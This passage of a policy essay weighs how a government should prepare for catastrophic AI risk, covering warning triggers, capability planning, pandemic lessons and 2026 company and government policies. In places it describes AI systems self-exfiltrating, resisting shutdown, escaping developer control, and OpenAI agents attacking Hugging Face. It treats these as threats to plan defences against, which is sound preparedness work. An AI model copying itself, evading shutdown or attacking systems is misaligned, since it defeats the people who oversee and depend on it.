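Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would put only negligible burdens on companies, with taxpayers bearing most of the cost. Their best evidence is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. They calculate that it would have required about five companies to send an email every few months, and they note that none objected to the basic idea. This is convincing for reporting but less so for security, because protecting a model from a foreign intelligence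 service could be expensive. Their security standard looks cheap partly because it is voluntary, although the government might make it a condition of federal contracts.

They also think governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on such preparations, even if a particular measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing. That goes too far for a minister with a fixed budget. In the invented country, readiness costs $20 billion, so it would break even if it lowered p by one in 30,000. That change is again too small to test.

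#### Is it too weak?

People who want strict rules immediately, such as requiring companies to prove their systems are safe before they get a licence, will find this strategy too weak. Winter and Bullock reply that restricting AI in democracies might not make a catastrophe less likely in the long run, because authoritarian countries would continue their research. Advanced AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. And governments have a poor record of predicting technology. In 1992, for example, the United States passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

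Their more practical reply is that a treaty against advanced AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so people who want one should support these measures in the meantime. Bullock (2026) accepts that someone confident that restriction would do more good than harm can reasonably say the strategy doesn't go far enough, but he thinks that person should still prefer it to the status quo. This is a good argument for adopting the measures, since none of them prevents a ban later, but it doesn't show that they are enough.

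The political climate has also changed since the essay appeared in April 2026. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive called in September for industry and government to pace the development of advanced AI, and others quickly agreed. The columnist would slow development first, then use the time to build checks against secret projects, independent tests of dangerous abilities and a shared system for monitoring incidents. Winter and Bullock would build similar institutions while development continues at full speed. The better order depends on whether the institutions would be ready before the danger arrives.

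Refusing to regulate can also be hard to undo. In 2025, Congress considered stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed it partly because Congress passes so few laws (only 27 in 2023) that it would probably not have reversed the ban or replaced the state rules with federal ones. This is also a problem for their own strategy, because a government that waits for a warning before it asks for the power to restrict AI may not get that power in time.

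#### Does it invite overreach?

Other critics worry that a government with more power to regulate will use it unnecessarily. Bullock and Winter answer that most of their measures only help officials gather information, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They admit they can't promise that nobody will abuse the new powers.

They share this worry and leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals, because a government might use such powers to entrench itself or punish its political enemies. They cite a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for wartime emergencies and foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet they add that a government might need exactly those powers in a real emergency. A reader of Bullock's article raised the related concern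 that it is now harder to build an expert staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which has often regulated technology, because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the agency is not independent of the president.

Leaving out emergency powers makes the strategy safer but less complete. The minister might learn from reports and tests that a system was dangerous but have no power to stop it. She could ask the legislature to grant her a narrow power in advance, which she could use only after a specified observation and which would expire unless renewed. That would limit the opportunity for abuse and avoid a long debate during a crisis.

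### Evidence that may come too late

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments risk acting either too early or too late. Preparation eases this dilemma because a government that has already hired experts and set up tests can collect evidence sooner and respond faster.

People may also be slow to recognise evidence when a trend is exponential. Winter and Bullock cite epidemiologists who dismissed Covid-19 in early 2020 because it was less common than flu. They also cite the International Energy Agency, which predicted for more than a decade that solar power's growth would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. A minister who waits until an AI danger looks large may have much less time to act than she thinks.

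Preparation can't help if decisive evidence doesn't come in time. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) thinks experts will probably not resolve their basic disagreements about AI safety until it is too late to change course. Irving, until recently chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, believes that people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide whether humanity survives. He puts the chance of extinction at 50%, a rough estimate meant to reflect how open those disagreements are. He concludes that AI development should be paused now.

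One of Irving's reasons, according to Tom Reed, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is that all the evidence for AI companies' safety plans comes from models that are still less capable than people in important ways. The plans are plausible, but this evidence may not show whether they would work for more capable systems. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, although he accepts it might take 10 to 20.

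The 80,000 Hours interview includes an example of the kind of disagreement Irving has in mind. Rohin Shah, a former colleague of his at DeepMind, has been somewhat reassured because developers will mostly train models on tasks lasting a week or at most a month. His reasoning is that a model can't take over the world in that time, so its training wouldn't teach it to try. Irving called this argument "completely wrong". Both men know the technology well, and it is hard to see what test on present models would change either's mind.

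Irving's argument is a strong reason not to demand certainty before acting. But the minister only needs enough evidence to tell whether p is above the level at which she would restrict AI, and some of that evidence could come from weaker models. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was evidence of this kind, though people could still argue over what it implied about the risk of extinction.

If, as he says, experiments on weaker models can't settle the disagreements, several more years of such experiments during a pause might not either, and the minister would have no clear basis for ending the pause. Supporters can reply that researchers would at least have more time to develop better theories and tests, and that people would still be alive to use them.

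### When waiting is worth the risk

The minister can work out how likely a timely warning has to be. Suppose she thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. Being ready to restrict AI costs $0.02 trillion on top of the hedge. Let q be the chance that, if p is 5%, she gets a true warning in time to act. Assume for now that she never gets a false one, and that the hedge doesn't change p.

If she restricts AI now, her expected loss in trillions of dollars is 3.2 + 300p, as before. If she waits and never restricts it, her expected loss is 0.32 + 600p. If p is 5% and a warning comes, restriction costs her $3 trillion but halves her $30 trillion expected loss from extinction, so she saves a net $12 trillion.

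| Policy | Loss if p is 0.1% | Loss if p is 5% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 3.5 | 18.2 | 10.85 |
| Wait, with no chance of a warning | 0.92 | 30.32 | 15.62 |
| Wait, with a certain warning if p is 5% | 0.92 | 18.32 | 9.62 |

There is only a one-in-two chance that p is 5%, so the warning saves an average of $6q trillion. The expected loss from waiting is therefore $(15.62 − 6q) trillion, which is less than $10.85 trillion only if q is above about 80%. The required chance is so high because waiting saves at most $1.23 trillion compared with restricting now, and could cost $4.77 trillion.

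A chance of 80% is also harder to reach than it sounds. A sign of danger has to appear early enough, the tests have to detect it, officials have to accept the result, and the restriction has to take effect in time. If each step has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, q is only 66%. Raising q above 80% would take about a 95% chance at each step. If Irving is right that the main disputes will stay unresolved until too late, q is probably far below 80%.

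Readiness is still worth buying for a minister who has decided not to restrict AI yet. The hedge alone has an expected loss of $15.6 trillion, so the extra $0.02 trillion for readiness is worth paying if q is above about one in 300.

The result also depends on how likely she thinks the higher value of p is. If she thought there was a 20% chance that p was 5%, waiting would be better whenever q was above 15%. If she thought the chance was 70%, q would have to be above 92%. An official who doubts that the danger is high can reasonably wait even with an unreliable warning system.

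#### If late restriction works less well

So far the calculation assumes that restriction halves p whether it comes early or late. This assumption favors waiting, because by the time a warning comes, more companies may know how to build dangerous systems, and copies of those systems may have spread. The country may also have already been exposed to some of the risk.

If late restriction removed 45% of p instead of half, waiting would be better than restricting now only if q were above about 91%. If it removed less than about 42%, waiting would be worse even if the warning were certain to come. But a late restriction might cost less because it would last for fewer years. If it cost half as much and still halved p, q would only have to be above about 71%.

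The minister should also consider whether she could lift an early restriction. Suppose that its $3 trillion cost is spread evenly over ten years and that, if p is only 0.1%, she is sure to learn this within two years. She could then end the restriction, which would save $2.4 trillion and give up at most $0.3 trillion of protection. The expected loss from restricting now would fall to about $9.8 trillion, and waiting would be better only if q was above 97%. This makes an easily reversible restriction much more attractive than a permanent one. But if wolajacy is right that investment would not return after a pause, lifting the restriction would recover much less.

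### How to write a trigger

A trigger is an observation that people decide in advance will set off a particular measure. Holden Karnofsky set out this approach for AI in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calling it "if-then commitments". If a model shows a certain dangerous ability, then somebody takes a certain protective measure. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, the original proposal was meant for nation states, but AI developers adopted it voluntarily. The main attraction of if-then commitments is that people can agree on a response without predicting when the dangerous ability will arrive.

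Companies' thresholds are a poor substitute for a government's own. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. *Capability-Based Planning* adds that nobody can reliably confirm that a model has crossed a threshold. Companies can also weaken their commitments when rivals don't match them, as Anthropic did in 2026.

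A usable trigger needs an observation, someone to verify it, a response, a deadline, and proof that officials can carry out the response in time. The table compares two invented triggers, one vague and one more useful.

| Part | Vague version | More useful version |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A model becomes dangerous | In a sealed test, a model copies itself to another computer and keeps running for a day after the testers try to shut it down |
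| Verification | Its developer reports the result | A government laboratory runs the test and a second laboratory repeats it |
| Response | The regulator takes appropriate action | The regulator suspends the model and stops the training of any larger one |
| Deadline | Promptly | Two weeks to verify the result, then three days to suspend the model |
| Proof | A written plan | A yearly exercise in which officials and data centres shut down a harmless system within three days |

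The observation that triggers a response should describe what a model can do, because indirect measures such as training cost go out of date quickly. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, since amending a law takes many months. This makes a trigger more accurate but less dependable, because an agency under pressure could raise the threshold just before a model reached it. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agency improve the test but require the legislature's consent to weaken the response.

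The verifier has to be independent of the company and able to see what the company's systems are doing. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a response triggered by OpenAI's reports could not have started any sooner.

To set the deadline, officials should add up the time each step takes. Suppose six months pass between the first reliable sign of danger and the arrival of a system that people can't stop. An unprepared government might need three months to verify the sign, nine to pass a law and two to enforce it, so the restriction would come eight months too late. With a laboratory, a law and a practised plan already in place, the whole process might take less than two months.

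#### How sensitive a trigger should be

A more sensitive trigger catches more real dangers but also causes more false alarms. In the minister's calculation, a false alarm means that she restricts AI when p is only 0.1%, at a net loss of $2.7 trillion. There is a 50% chance that p is that low, so each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate costs her $13.5 billion on average, while each point added to q saves $60 billion. She should therefore accept up to about four extra points of false alarms to gain one point of q. This favours a sensitive trigger, although repeated false alarms could make the public and the legislature ignore a real one.

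Officials can make the response stronger as the evidence improves. After one worrying test result, they might delay a single model's release for thirty days while other laboratories repeat the test. If those laboratories confirm the result, officials would impose a wider restriction. The initial delay is easy to reverse, so officials could use it on fairly weak evidence.

Most countries would also need help from abroad. The Korea Times puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. A country outside these three could suspend a dangerous model at home while its developer continued training a larger one elsewhere. The minister's trigger would then need an agreement that let her laboratory see foreign test results and committed other governments to act on them.

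### Finding out what the government cannot yet do

A trigger is of little use if the government can't carry out the response. *Capability-Based Planning* describes a way to find these gaps. Planners start with a range of possible crises and work out what a government would need to be able to do in each. For example, suppose an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers. Planners would ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge, whom that agency should consult, and what legal power it would have to make the cloud company shut the model down.

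Planners who study only the most likely crisis may prepare for the wrong one. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the resulting plans did not anticipate a disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread. *Capability-Based Planning* therefore selects scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. It covers loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks, and varies three features within each group, including whether anyone intended the harm.

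The researchers then describe each capability as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "models". For each scenario, they ask whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate how much it would help and what harm it might do to others. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings, such as choosing measures that are useful in most scenarios or considering only the worst.

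The team had time to rate only 13 of its 65 capabilities, at most twice each, so the results are mainly illustrative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most decision rules. When the team counted only measures that could decisively change the outcome, containing the spread of a deployed system came first and mobilising institutions fell almost to the bottom. So coordination may help in nearly every crisis but not be enough to end one.

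The pilot also suggests that governments would struggle most with the crises closest to extinction. They could rely partly on existing institutions after a biological attack or a cyberattack, but much less after losing control of an AI system. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a government that had most of them might still fail. If each of the 12 independently had a 98% chance of working, all of them would work only 78% of the time. That would keep q below the 80% the minister needs, even if the warning was certain.

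The method shows what to have ready but not when to use it, so the minister still has to decide for herself what should trigger each response. At very little cost, she can follow two of its recommendations now by naming the institution that will lead the response to each type of crisis and checking whether its staff have working contacts with AI companies, cloud providers and foreign regulators. *Capability-Based Planning* cites research by Chatham House, a British policy institute, which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19, rather than beforehand.

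## Check a policy for the ways hedges fail

The minister also has to judge other people's policies. A company may tell her that its safety rules already deal with the worst dangers, or a colleague may propose a law and call it insurance against extinction. Either could fail for reasons that have little to do with AI. She can check for six failures, all of which leave signs an outsider can look for before any disaster.

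| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| It covers only survivable harm, but its supporters present it as covering extinction | The introduction mentions extinction, but every measure assumes that people survive and stay in control |
| Nobody can enforce it | The organisation that would suffer from a breach also decides whether one has happened |
| The trigger is vague, or its owner can rewrite it | The text has phrases such as "unacceptable risk" but no test, or the threshold moves as a model approaches it |
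| Nobody has rehearsed the response | Officials can produce a plan, but not the date of the last drill or a list of what went wrong |
| It crowds out other work | Its staff came from another team, and nobody recorded what that team stopped doing |
| Nobody reviews it | The review date has passed, or the policy never had one |

Two public health programmes show how hedges fail. In 1976 the United States vaccinated tens of millions of people against a pandemic that never came. Before Covid-19, the United Kingdom was considered one of the best-prepared countries in the world, but it turned out to be badly prepared.

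### The swine flu programme of 1976

Early in 1976, a new influenza virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, but the illness was mostly mild, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes the government's response from the inside. David Sencer had a reputation to defend, because he ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, until a new health secretary dismissed him in February 1977.

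In March 1976 the CDC gave the health secretary four options. The government could leave vaccination to the market, offer it to everyone, buy vaccine only for groups it already looked after (such as soldiers), or run a federal programme without the states. The CDC recommended offering it to everyone, because the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. Officials also had to hurry, because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, and if farmers slaughtered their roosters as usual at the end of the season, production could not restart for months.

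One member of the CDC's advisory committee wanted to make the vaccine and store it. Edwin Kilbourne, whose laboratory developed the vaccine strain, firmly opposed waiting, and he still defends immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. The programme's later speed gives his view some support. It vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, and at that pace it would have needed nearly a year to reach all of the roughly 218 million Americans. If the government had waited for the virus to spread, it might have reached many of them too late.

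But the virus did not spread, and nobody had found it circulating outside Fort Dix when mass vaccination began in the autumn. By then the manufacturers had refused to release the vaccine unless the government covered injury claims, and Sencer and Millar think this convinced the public that something was wrong with it. In January, before the outbreak, the CDC had proposed a law to compensate people for such injuries, but the Surgeon General's office returned it with a note saying this was not a problem.

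Doctors then began to find Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, in vaccinated people. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review of the research, reports about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would mean roughly 450 cases in all. Later studies disagree about whether the vaccine was responsible. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December.

The original decision may have been right even though the alarm was false. The programme's direct cost was $137 million, which Sencer and Millar put at less than $500 million in 2006 dollars. At the minister's $6 million per life, saving about 83 expected lives would justify spending $500 million. A 1% chance of preventing 10,000 deaths would save 100 expected lives, which is enough to justify the direct cost before counting the harm from the vaccine.

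The programme's weakness was how it handled new information. The government could have committed in spring to making the vaccine and reconsidered in September whether to inject it, since these were separate decisions. Sencer and Millar describe no condition set in advance for holding the vaccine back if the virus failed to spread. They also say that President Ford's public backing made the programme harder to change or stop. The minister should therefore check what evidence would end an AI policy as well as what evidence would start it.

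Such a condition is harder to write for AI than for swine flu. Health officials knew how earlier pandemics had behaved, and they could learn something about this virus from a few quiet months. If a government restricts AI and nothing happens for a year, people can still disagree about whether the restriction worked or there was never any danger. The CDC also had a type of vaccine with a long record, and it counted the side effects as they appeared. Nobody has a tested defense against a hostile AI system, and the harm from delaying a useful system, such as a cure that arrives later, is much harder to count.

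### Preparedness before Covid-19

In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, the British government's three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. According to *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, the exercise produced 22 detailed lessons and the conclusion that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. When a committee of the National Security Council discussed pandemic flu the following February, nobody mentioned that conclusion.

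Ministers set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to act on the lessons, with a deadline of early 2018. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. In June 2020, months into the Covid-19 pandemic, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete.

So a government can rehearse a disaster and learn almost nothing from it. Cygnus also tested the wrong part of the response, because it began in the seventh week of an imagined outbreak and nobody practised stopping a virus at the start. No exercise in any of the four nations had tested mass contact tracing or a lockdown. South Korea, by contrast, had an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015. It then built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, which was ready in January 2020.

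From late 2018, officials moved from these preparations to Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. One senior official counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had forced the Cabinet Office to reorder its priorities. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told the inquiry that Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy. It had also built up stocks of critical medicines. Hallett accepts that Yellowhammer had benefits, but finds that the board would have missed its deadline even without it.

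Staff and medicines can move from one emergency to another, which gives the minister a reason to favor general preparations. But a laboratory that can test for a new disease, or test a new AI model, is available only if somebody has already built it.

#### What the rankings predicted

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their readiness for an epidemic and put the United States first, with 83.5 points out of 100. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues compared the scores with Covid-19 deaths in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020). If preparation had worked as the index assumed, countries with higher scores should have had fewer deaths per million. By July 2020 they tended to have slightly more, with a correlation of 0.31 (on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The share of the population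 aged 65 or over was a much better guide, and each extra percentage point went with a death rate about 10% higher.

Later work suggests that such rankings have some value, although many people had concluded they were worthless. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, point out that a country with a good health system counts its deaths more completely, so it can look worse than a country that misses half of them. They cite a study by Ledesma and colleagues that used age-adjusted estimates of all deaths above the normal level over two years and found fewer such deaths in countries with higher scores.

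The correlation between countries' scores and their death rates also changed over time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked it across the larger EU countries and the UK. It was 0.52 early in the pandemic and had disappeared by the end of 2020. By July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher scores went with lower death rates, as the index's designers would have expected. After correcting for missing data and age, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that countries with a 10% higher score had death rates about 10% lower after 300 days, though the margin of error ranged from no difference to nearly 20% lower.

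These comparisons cannot prove that preparation saved lives, because well-prepared countries differ from others in many ways, but they do show that the early verdict was too harsh. The part of the index most closely related to deaths in Ledesma's study measured things like effective government and public trust in health advice, which a minister cannot buy as she would buy masks. She should treat a high readiness score as evidence that the country has the equipment, and check separately whether people will use it well.

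Covid-19 is a fair model for a survivable AI disaster that unfolds over months. The UK had time to build mass testing from scratch during the pandemic, though at great cost, and researchers could correct their first conclusions using two years of mortality data from many countries. An AI system that escaped control might leave no time to build missing defences, and nobody could use data from an extinction to improve the index.

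### Distraction and complacency

Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from more important work on harms that AI already causes, such as job losses and discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people.

Hoes and Gilardi ran the three experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten the items from real news in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then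 rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and also raised concern about immediate harms by 0.18 points. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

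One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of comparisons, and the third and largest experiment found no such effect. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading of mixed results.

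A survey of this kind measures what people think after reading a few headlines, not how a legislature uses its time over several years or which grant applications a research council turns down. People can worry about two dangers at once, but money a minister spends on one is not available for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes herself claims only, in a University of Zurich statement, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

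The claim about institutions needs its own evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues against one version, which says that talk of extinction increases investment in AI and creates hype that distracts people from real harms. The success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk, and more investment need not mean less attention to harm. The paper gives more weight to the worry that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could draw attention away from present harms, but it questions whether their influence comes from talk of extinction.

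The minister can check for crowding out in her own budget. In the invented country, the partial hedge saves an expected $2 from survivable disasters per dollar spent. If that is its only benefit, taking the money from a health programme that returns $3 per dollar leaves the country worse off. If the hedge also removes 8% of a 1% extinction risk, as in the coverage sum, it returns $6.80 per dollar and is the better use of the money. So she has to compare the two programmes to tell whether extinction policy crowds out something better, and the comparison depends partly on her view of p.

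Campaigners have a reason to blur what a policy covers in the other direction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that want the public to engage with AI policy, tested messages on 1,063 people. Their paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argues that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action, and that people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. If it is right, a politician might present a measure against extinction as a way to protect jobs. The minister should judge the measure by the outcomes it affects, however it is presented.

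#### Whether small measures reassure people too much

The opposite worry is that modest precautions make people complacent. Hoes and Gilardi did not test this, since none of their headlines described a precaution. One suggestive case comes from the British inquiry. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told Hallett that he had found the existence of the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board "reassuring", because it seemed to show that everything was under control. The board had stopped meeting within months of his appointment.

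This is one politician's account, given after the event, and he might have done no more if the board had never existed. But the belief that Britain was among the best-prepared countries was widespread, and it persisted even after an exercise had found the opposite. A minister can easily guard against this kind of reassurance by asking when the responsible body last met and how many of its tasks are unfinished. If its officials can't answer, she should assume that the country lacks the protection.

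### What company policies leave out

Most existing plans for extreme AI risk belong to AI companies. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that these policies concentrate on preventing a disaster and neglect how different organisations would respond together if prevention failed. For example, a model might copy itself out of its developer's control but fail to make itself more capable. Mengesha finds no explicit trigger or response for such a case in current policies, so it is unclear whether it would count as an emergency and who would decide.

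Companies have little reason to fill this gap. A company that keeps staff on standby or slows its own work bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit. A precise trigger also limits what managers can do under competitive pressure, so they prefer a vague one. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments modelled on climate policy, players who did not know where the threshold for catastrophe lay stopped contributing to a common defence, even when they understood the stakes and wanted everyone to cooperate.

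Mengesha proposes a public register of responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file what they would do and at what point. The authority running the register could then see where plans conflict and what nobody has planned for. A company might also deposit a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

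The bond would have to be large, because a company that expected to earn $1 billion from a release would hardly give up the release to save a $10 million bond. Even without bonds, the register would let people discover conflicts between their plans before a crisis, at a low cost. Mengesha still thinks prevention matters most for existential risk, so the register supplements prevention.

### Applying the checklist to policies of 2026

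By December 2026 the minister has several real policies to judge. The table's entry for the European Union describes its AI Act as adopted in 2024.

| Policy | Outcome covered | Trigger | Enforcer | What happens if it is missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Catastrophic harm, including from misaligned AI systems and new weapons | Thresholds that Anthropic sets and can change | Anthropic's executives and board | Criticism and lost trust |
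| OpenAI's training pauses | Harm from its latest models during training | OpenAI's own judgement | OpenAI | OpenAI decides when to resume |
| Anthropic's pause in releases | Harm that depends on general access to new models | Anthropic's own judgement | Anthropic | Anthropic decides when to resume |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Serious, large-scale harm from the most capable models | A threshold of training computation, or a decision by the European Commission | The Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

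#### Anthropic's policy and its pause

Anthropic promised in its earlier policy to delay potentially dangerous development. It removed that promise in version 3.0, from February 2026. Anthropic will no longer stop work on a model it classes as dangerous if a competitor has already released one that is as good or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The company blamed the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal rules. Gulf News reports that it also argued that pausing alone would let less careful rivals dominate the industry, making everyone less safe.

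Anthropic's reasoning is sound for a single company, because a pause by one developer may barely change p if rivals quickly fill the gap. But when several companies adopt the same exception, the least careful of them sets the standard for all. This is a strong reason to give control of the trigger to a government, which can apply it to every company at once.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance. He still thinks it broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make later agreements between companies and governments harder. He adds that Holden Karnofsky, who set out the idea of if-then commitments in 2024, supported the change and now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. In a companion post on the details, which has the same title, he calls the new version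 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can alter it at any time.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for two of the most serious dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. The new thresholds may be more accurate, and publishing the changes lets outsiders object. But a government relying on either threshold would have had to check whether its own protection had changed.

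The policy does better on review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is a public archive of goals that the company has completed or changed. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October. The British readiness board would have benefited from goals this specific, though Anthropic itself judges whether it has met them. Version 3.0 provides for outside experts to review the company's risk reports, which could partly correct that.

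Then, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports the chief executive's explanation that safety and security measures have to keep up with the pace of development. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development nine months earlier but still held back its products, which counts against the view that companies act only when a rule binds them. The minister still can't rely on the pause, because Anthropic could lift it whenever it chose.

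A pause in public releases can keep a new model away from criminals, but it does not by itself stop the company from training the model or using it internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in testing, so a pause would not have stopped them.

#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls, according to Gulf News, and it paused training again in September. Halting real training is better evidence that a company can stop than any written plan, so OpenAI does well on rehearsal. It does poorly on enforcement, because the company decided when to stop, how much to stop and when the new controls were good enough. A government that wanted to rely on such a pause would need its own access to the evidence and the power to extend the pause.

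#### Governments' policies

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law. President Trump has explained his reluctance to go further by saying that he does not want limits that leave the United States second to China. Falling behind is a real drawback of acting alone, and Anthropic makes a similar argument about its rivals. An accord could reduce this problem if every signatory trusted the others to comply, but they would need a way to check compliance to have that trust.

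A state measure such as Illinois's SB 315 has a different enforcement problem, because Congress could take away even clear state powers with a ban on state AI laws like the one it considered in 2025. Before relying on any state law, the minister's American counterpart should ask which duties would survive such a ban.

Of the policies in the table, the European Union's has the clearest enforcer. From August 2026, the AI Act as adopted allows the Commission to demand information about a general-purpose model, ask its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a developer that refuses. The Act presumes that a model is in the riskiest class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold the Commission can revise without a new law.

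The Act is weaker against the danger that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. It mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and a fine deters only a company that still controls its system and expects to stay in business. The minister can use the Act as a model for enforcing rules against survivable harm. To guard against extinction as well, she would need the power to stop dangerous training before the model goes on sale, and an agreement with the countries where that training takes place.
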